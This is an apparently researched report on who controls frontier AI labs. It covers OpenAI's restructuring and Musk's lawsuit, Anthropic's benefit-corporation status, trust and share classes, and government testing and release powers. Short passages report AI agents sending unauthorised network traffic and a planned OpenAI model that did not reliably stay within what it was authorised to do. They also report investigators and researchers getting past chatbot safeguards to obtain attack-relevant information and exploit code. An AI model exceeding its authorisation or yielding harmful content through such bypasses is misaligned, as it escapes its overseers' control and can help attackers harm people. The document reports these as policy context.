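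It is less clear that investors would have refused capped shares if OpenAI had offered nothing else. The capped company raised over $13 billion from Microsoft. Later investors had reason to hold out for ordinary shares once they knew OpenAI was planning to issue them, so SoftBank's condition doesn't show what it would have accepted otherwise. A cap of ten times the investment would have been generous at a company worth $500 billion, since investors would reach it only if their shares rose tenfold. However, OpenAI's rivals were offering uncapped shares, and even a cap that investors never expect to reach makes a stake harder to value and sell.

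A company can also issue ordinary shares while a nonprofit controls it. OpenAI first planned to remove both the profit cap and the nonprofit's control, but investors bought shares even after the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control. This suggests that investors cared much more about removing the cap than about ending nonprofit control, or that they didn't expect the nonprofit to use its power against them.

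### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million before he left the board in 2018. In 2024 Musk, who now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 reorganisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

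On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI, which had announced the capped-profit company in 2019, replied that he should have known much earlier.

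Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings. The attorneys general had agreed not to object to the reorganisation, and Musk's case ended without a ruling on the merits, so no court has decided whether the nonprofit received a fair price.

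Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but he normally can't do so while claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still before the trial court. He asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case. The judge had expressed doubts about the competition claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's company xAI has a separate case before the Ninth Circuit over alleged theft of trade secrets.

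### The planned stock market listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public. OpenAI revealed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, but said "it may be a while", because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* reports that he cited AI safety and said that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Brockman expects OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027.

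Altman's safety explanation may be sincere, but market conditions had also worsened. OpenAI had tried to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation before settling for less, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The delay also leaves the public with less information for now, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks.

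A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because OpenAI could sell shares that carry no vote on directors. If OpenAI issued new shares in the listing, the Foundation's percentage of the company would fall. California's memorandum doesn't include a public share sale among the events that require 21 days' notice, so Bonta might not learn the date before the public does.

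## Public benefit corporations and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), rather than on a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI's business took the same legal form in 2025. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its board. Before the listing in November 2026, Anthropic also created a special share that gives its seven founders a majority of the ordinary votes.

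### What the law requires of directors

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to put stockholders' returns first, even if the law lets them consider other people's interests. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter.

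Anthropic's charter gives its public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. In the 2021 version, which Willison (2026) quotes, the purpose was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Anthropic could cite either wording to justify releasing a powerful model or withholding it.

The statute doesn't rank the three interests. A court will accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in it and didn't choose something that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion a year, but tests suggest a small chance that it could help someone build a weapon. A board that studied the tests would probably be safe in court whether it released the model or held it back.

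Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion, which is 15,000 times the $2 million minimum for a listed company.

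The general public can't bring such a case. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them or because they would gain from its public benefit. Anthropic's broad purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, shows why legislators might have limited the duty this way. Everyone has an interest in that purpose, so both people who wanted a model released and people who wanted it stopped could sue. Someone injured by a product can still sue for that injury, as with any company. But Delaware's attorney general doesn't supervise a PBC's purpose as she supervises OpenAI's foundation, which is a charity.

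The law also requires little disclosure. A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it. Since 2020 it has also been able to give up its PBC status with only the ordinary vote for a charter amendment, where Delaware used to require two thirds of the stockholders. Musk's xAI, which began as a PBC in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it.

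Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's PBC status more significant than OpenAI's foundation and said it might lead some investors to discount the shares. But OpenAI's business has the same legal duty, and the foundation can also dismiss the business's directors, so the duty alone doesn't support the comparison. Anthropic considered PBC status too weak. Its 2023 announcement says the status permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it, and presents the trust as a way to supply the missing incentive.

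### The trust as designed in 2023

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its stockholders' interests with those of everyone else it affects. In most trusts, a beneficiary can take a negligent trustee to court. The LTBT has no beneficiaries, so the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough.

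Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it phased in this power so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a larger one affects society more and needs more checks.

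The trust also receives notice before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. The notice gives trustees time to act through their directors, but the trustees have no veto of their own.

Most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to other companies.

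### Five classes of shares

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust. A later draft added the founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven versions. Before Anthropic made the prospectus public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the aim as protection from outside shareholders.

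*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) describe the share classes. "General matters" in the table include electing every director the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on general matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
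| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

OpenAI also has Class N shares, but they give its foundation its power over the board. Anthropic's Class N shares give its partners no votes, and they usually become Class A shares if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Lichtenberg reports that another 846.8 million of these non-voting shares, roughly 5% of the company, went to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

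The two percentages for Classes A and F don't depend on how many shares exist, so Anthropic can keep issuing stock without weakening the founders' voting power. The founders decide how to use the Class F share by majority vote, so any four of the seven can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes.

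The founders also own ordinary shares. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, the founders own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes. The pledge reduces their financial reason to sell a dangerous model, but it doesn't give stockholders or the public a way to overrule them.

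The Class F share has no expiry date. But if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If exactly three founders remain, the transition does not begin, and any two of them could direct a majority of the votes.

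Once Class F is gone, the Class A holders decide general matters, while the trust still elects most of the board. The Standard reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares would need several years to replace even the directors those shares elect. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission might acquire the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

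The trust was created to be independent of management. But because it elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder and the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

### Whether the trust is powerless

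Critics suspected that the trust had little real power well before the listing. Stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and outsiders didn't know how large a majority they needed. The trust agreement still wasn't public in early October 2026. In loops' reading of the charter, the trust had also signed a separate voting agreement that might commit it to appoint directors in certain ways. That agreement wasn't public either.

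The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by October. That left three trust directors and three others, so the trust didn't have the majority it was entitled to, and filling the seat was entirely up to the trustees. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

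Another complaint is that the trustees include no AI safety specialist. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. He served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. thezvi calls this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees don't evaluate models, so they may not need to know how to run the tests, but they do need to know whether their directors are asking the right questions, and that is harder without a specialist.

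The designers reply that Anthropic never expected the trust to intervene in daily business. The company wanted directors to know that disinterested people could replace them, so that they would weigh the public's interests before a crisis. On this view, few visible interventions would be weak evidence that the trust is powerless. The designers also defend the override, arguing that a structure nobody could change would be dangerous if it contained a mistake, and that the rising supermajority makes the override harder to use as the stakes grow.

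This is a fair answer to the charge that the trust does nothing, but the override remains a problem. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Earlier readings of the charter suggest how this might work. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found two supermajority thresholds connected with the trust's stock in an older version. One was 85% of the general vote, and the other combined the founders' shares with large majorities of the investors' preferred shares. AI Lab Watch doubted that the clause containing these thresholds was the failsafe and suggested that the failsafe might be in the trust agreement.

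loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force before the listing. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, so any way of dismantling the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement.

The claim by thezvi is plausible but unconfirmed. Employees' Class E shares exist only for votes on special matters, and changing the trust could well be one of them, but this is an inference from the purpose of the shares. It also doesn't establish how large a majority the founders and employees would need, or whether the trustees could block them.

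If thezvi is right, the trust faces a different threat from the one critics worried about in 2023. Overriding the trust once required the support of outside investors, but that power would now belong to people who work at the company. Investors would find it harder to abolish the trust for profit, but it would be least secure in a dispute with the founders, when its independence matters most.

### A dispute over halting a profitable model

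The trust's directors might want to withdraw a model that earns billions of dollars because new tests suggest it could cause serious harm, while the founders think the tests are misleading. The directors would probably have seen the evidence, because The Standard names two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and the trust appointed both.

The board votes first. If all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three and order the company to stop selling the model. With one trust seat empty, the vote is tied at three to three. If the old tie-break rule still applies, Dario Amodei decides and the model stays on sale. The trustees can change the result by filling the seat before the vote.

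If management delays, the board can dismiss the chief executive, but NDTV Profit explains that the trust cannot. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to rely on their four directors. If one of the four was afraid to act, the trustees could remove that director and elect another. They could also remove all four for being too cautious, if the founders persuaded them that the tests were wrong.

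The founders' 50.1% of the votes would help them little at this point. Those votes let them choose the other three directors, who already agree with them. Under Delaware's default rule, only the shares that elected a director can remove that director without cause, and a disagreement over a model isn't cause. Stockholders also can't order a board to sell a particular product.

The founders couldn't amend the charter to take away the trust's seats without support from the trust's side. In Delaware, the board has to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the founders have only three of the seven directors. A class of stock also gets its own vote on any change that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The founders could veto amendments the board proposed, but that wouldn't help them put the model back on sale.

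If the founders and employees can change the trust without its consent, the founders could ask employees to help remove its power over the board. Employees whose shares gain from the model's profits might well agree. This is less certain because, thezvi reports, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most, though their charities would still receive less if the share price fell.

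Lawsuits would probably change nothing. An investor with $2 million of stock could sue the board for failing to balance the three interests. The trust's directors would reply that they had studied the evidence and had nothing to gain personally, and a court would probably accept that. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so investors can hardly claim they didn't know.

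If the founders won and the model stayed on sale, an investor who objected could sue and would face the same test. The trust itself appears unable to bring this kind of case, because it owns one share with no economic value, far short of $2 million. People who feared the model couldn't bring one either. They could sue for damage only after the model harmed them.

On paper, the trust's directors win unless their fourth seat is empty or the override works as thezvi describes. In practice, the founders could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as a similar threat defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. But they might lose the Class F share by leaving. If resigning from Anthropic ended their membership of the company that holds it, a mass resignation would start the 90-day count towards the share's redemption.

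### Founder control at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Three of Anthropic's main competitors also have stockholders who can't be outvoted, but none has a trust like Anthropic's. Mark Zuckerberg has held about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Before SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, Elon Musk had nearly 80% of the votes and a little over 40% of the equity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the listing as concentrating power in him.

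If Meta's directors withdrew a model against Zuckerberg's wishes, he could use his votes to replace the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders can replace three directors. Power at Anthropic is also spread among seven people, though they have worked together for years and several run the company.

A lab inside a larger company has even less independence. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure that would protect their technology from purely commercial control, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's directors can overrule the lab on any release, and only Alphabet's stockholders elect those directors.

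Special shares for founders have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found more than one class of stock at 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025. Since 1980, technology companies with such shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused this, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it, and those companies' shares might have done well anyway.

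Founder control protects a company from its shareholders, however the founder uses that freedom. Anthropic says its founders will use it to serve the mission. Meta used it to resist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. In that case, the shareholders were closer to the public interest than the founder was.

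A better precedent for the trust is the New York Times Company. A family trust holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors, which prevents outside investors from changing the newspaper's character. That arrangement has lasted for decades, but the family has a financial stake and a family name to protect. Anthropic's trustees have neither, so they are more independent but have less reason to fight outside investors.

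### Whether a charter can replace accountability to the public

Anthropic's explanation of the trust contains most of an argument that a well-designed company could govern powerful AI without direct public control:

1. Advanced AI can greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company.
2. Directors who answer only to stockholders will give those people too little weight.
3. A charter can put most of the board in the hands of people who have no money at stake.
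4. Those people will use their power for the public.
5. The public therefore doesn't need any control of its own.

Anthropic itself asserts the first two claims. It compares AI with factory pollution and systemic risk from banks, which harm people who aren't party to the deal. The second claim needs some qualification, because a dangerous product can also ruin stockholders. But stockholders of a limited company can lose only what they invested, while a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else, so stockholders will accept more risk than the public would.

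The third premise is partly true. Anthropic has given the trust four of its seven board seats, and investors bought the shares anyway. But unlike a law, such a charter needs the consent of the company's founders and investors, who are unlikely to accept one they can't change. This is why Anthropic's charter has an override.

Most of the disagreement should be about the fourth premise. Having no money at stake removes one reason for the trustees to neglect the public without giving them a reason to serve it. The trustees choose their own successors, and loops found no requirement for the trust to file anything publicly. People harmed by the trustees' decisions could not vote them out or sue them for neglecting their duty.

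The Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent without the limits that elected officials place on public bodies such as the Federal Reserve. Defenders of the trust could compare the two, since the Fed is deliberately independent of voters and sets interest rates without outside approval. But the Fed's independence covers only certain decisions. The president nominates its governors, the Senate confirms them, its chair testifies to Congress, and Congress can rewrite the law that gives it its powers.

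Even wise and well-informed trustees might not make the public safer, because a charter binds only the company that adopts it. If Anthropic's directors halted a model, customers could switch to a similar one from a company whose founder answers to nobody. In 2023, Anthropic argued only that laws and social norms hadn't caught up with AI, so the company needed better governance in the meantime. On that view, the trust is a stopgap and should be compared with the weak rules of 2023 rather than with good regulation.

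A charter could provide more public accountability than Anthropic's does. loops wants the company to publish the trust and voting agreements, which would at least let outsiders see who can overrule whom. Anthropic could go further and give some power to people it didn't choose, either by letting a public body appoint one of the trustees or by giving an attorney general the right to enforce the trust, like the enforcement power that the attorneys general of Delaware and California have over OpenAI's foundation.

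## Who knows what the models can do, and who decides on their release

The charters of OpenAI and Anthropic determine who can overrule whom inside each company. People outside the companies depend on three other powers: to know what a model can do, to decide whether a company trains or releases it, and to enforce that decision if the company disagrees. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish building, checking and stopping, and argue that no structure connects the people who do each.

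The labs know the most about their models and make nearly all the decisions to train and release them. Government testers see many models before the public does, but mainly because the labs let them. Governments can enforce decisions but rarely have, and two that did used laws that weren't written for AI. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to make OpenAI take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023, and the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic restrict two models in June 2026.

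### What labs disclose and what public bodies test

Labs tell the public much more about how well their models perform than about how they built them. For example, Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable models were released without training code. With a major release, a lab usually publishes a "system card" that describes its safety tests and their results, but the lab chooses most of the tests and decides what to include. Outsiders have to rely on labs' own measurements even for important trends, such as how much of Anthropic's research Claude does.

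Labs can also hide a model's limits from the people using it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to pass some requests for help with AI development to a weaker model without telling the user, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. It gave up the secrecy after AI developers and researchers complained.

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives its newer name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind,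 Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms under which CAISI can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities and with staff from other agencies. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because NIST doesn't say how long the tests took or how many important models CAISI missed. CAISI cannot require changes, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

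Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with materially improving the security of the company's systems. This is a lab's own account of its partners, but it suggests that outside testers find problems the lab's staff miss.

The public may now learn less from this work. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. President Trump had just signed an executive order giving intelligence and security agencies a larger role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, will run classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough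 to count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that an NSA official wants access to all the models but would not say which companies are taking part in the White House's testing programme. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised the programme's rules in August without publishing them. The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models they cover and whether participating labs can still share their models with foreign governments. If they can't,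 Britain's AI Security Institute could lose much of its early access to models.

The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its testers found no problem or found one that the lab ignored.

Public bodies can test a released model without asking its developer. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did this covertly in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials to compare the companies, and the GAO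 agreed. This kind of testing is possible only after a model has been released.

Even complete access to a lab's records would leave gaps in outsiders' knowledge, because the lab itself may not understand what the records show. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found several incidents it had overlooked.

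### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction right but said the details needed work.

Embedded evaluators could see much that CAISI probably can't. A tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks learns little about how the lab uses it internally or which warnings staff raised during training. This gap is serious if the danger comes from a model the lab never releases, as it did in OpenAI's incidents that summer.

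The evaluators' usefulness will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they can publish without the lab's approval, and what happens when they disagree with management. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators who neither take money from the lab nor answer to it, even if they work in its building. American bank regulators also keep examiners on site at the largest banks, but those regulators can order a bank to change its practices. An AI evaluator could rely only on a contract or a voluntary promise, such as the White House accord of September 2026, which also provides for outside auditors.

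### Decisions the companies made themselves

The labs have sometimes held models back without being ordered to. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it generally because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Instead, Anthropic let selected organisations use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and later extended access to about 150 more. This was probably safer than a general release, but it meant that a private company chose which organisations could find and fix their weaknesses first.

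OpenAI made several similar decisions later in the year. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September it announced a broader pause after another incident involving its agents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

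These pauses must have cost OpenAI some revenue, so they are evidence that a lab will sometimes put safety ahead of sales. But OpenAI's managers decided on the pauses and could also decide when to end them. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, and no outsider had to agree that they were good enough.

A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place before it develops or releases more dangerous models. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026, and that under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise would have been most useful when competitors were close behind.

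### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the United States.

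Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department therefore decided on the restriction, though it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

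Anthropic says this method gave attackers almost nothing new, but most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. The order didn't explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence at first. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so an easy way around the safeguards would be serious. After three days, officials may not have known whether the method could enable anything worse.

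Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

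The US government used its power to stop the release of one Anthropic model, Fable 5, to find out more about later ones. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also says it will lend staff and computing capacity to the government's testers.

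### Whether the United States now licenses models

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now controls releases without a law establishing that control. Trump's order of 2 June expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, yet ten days later the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had permitted OpenAI to launch it broadly.

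This is good evidence that the government influenced the timing of two important releases. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Still, two cases in one month don't show that every new model needs approval. The Center for American Progress is also an advocacy group that strongly opposes the administration. Adam Conner wrote both its article and the one about the unpublished rules, so the two aren't independent judgments.

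Unlike in a proper licensing system, a developer can't read the conditions or easily appeal. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The article warns that a president could approve one company's model and block a rival's for political reasons, and nobody outside would see why. It recommends that Congress give the executive temporary power to restrict models, provided that the executive publishes its reasons and developers can go to court. Anthropic, which objected to the June order, similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

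### What the laws allow public bodies to do

The European Union has the strongest powers written specifically for AI. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce the duties only from August 2026.

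| Law | What a public body can do | Since when | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand information, test, restrict or recall a model, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | No fine or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 | Not yet in force |
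| US export controls | Require a licence before foreign nationals can use a model | Before 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

California's law gives the state more information but no say over releases. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain significant changes to it, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but the lab still decides what to promise, and it can remove a commitment, such as one to pause, if it no longer wants to be bound by it.

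The penalties are also small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The European maximum is much higher, but it depends on the previous year's turnover, so a fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 could reach about $138 million. Under both laws, the bad publicity and the demands for documents may matter more than the money. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market would matter even more, although it would not stop the developer from training the next model or selling it elsewhere.

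New York's law resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to National Law Review, the federal government has published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would go further. It would make developers give the NSA access to a covered model before release, and information about its training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

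A full review could outlast a model's lead, which is typically only about seven weeks. The bill also would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because a review before release can't replace the power to act afterwards. Anthropic says the US government was among those who tested the safeguards before launch, but officials still stepped in after the release because of the Amazon report.

The bill may not survive in its present form, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being reworked to require more incident reporting, and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

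### Whether private decisions lack democratic authority

Critics object to private control even where the companies decide well. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues this about the "constitution" Anthropic published in January 2026, a 79-page description of the values it wants Claude to have. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind and doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He objects that people in dozens of countries use a model whose values a team in San Francisco chose. Those people can read what Anthropic decided, but publication doesn't give them any authority over it.

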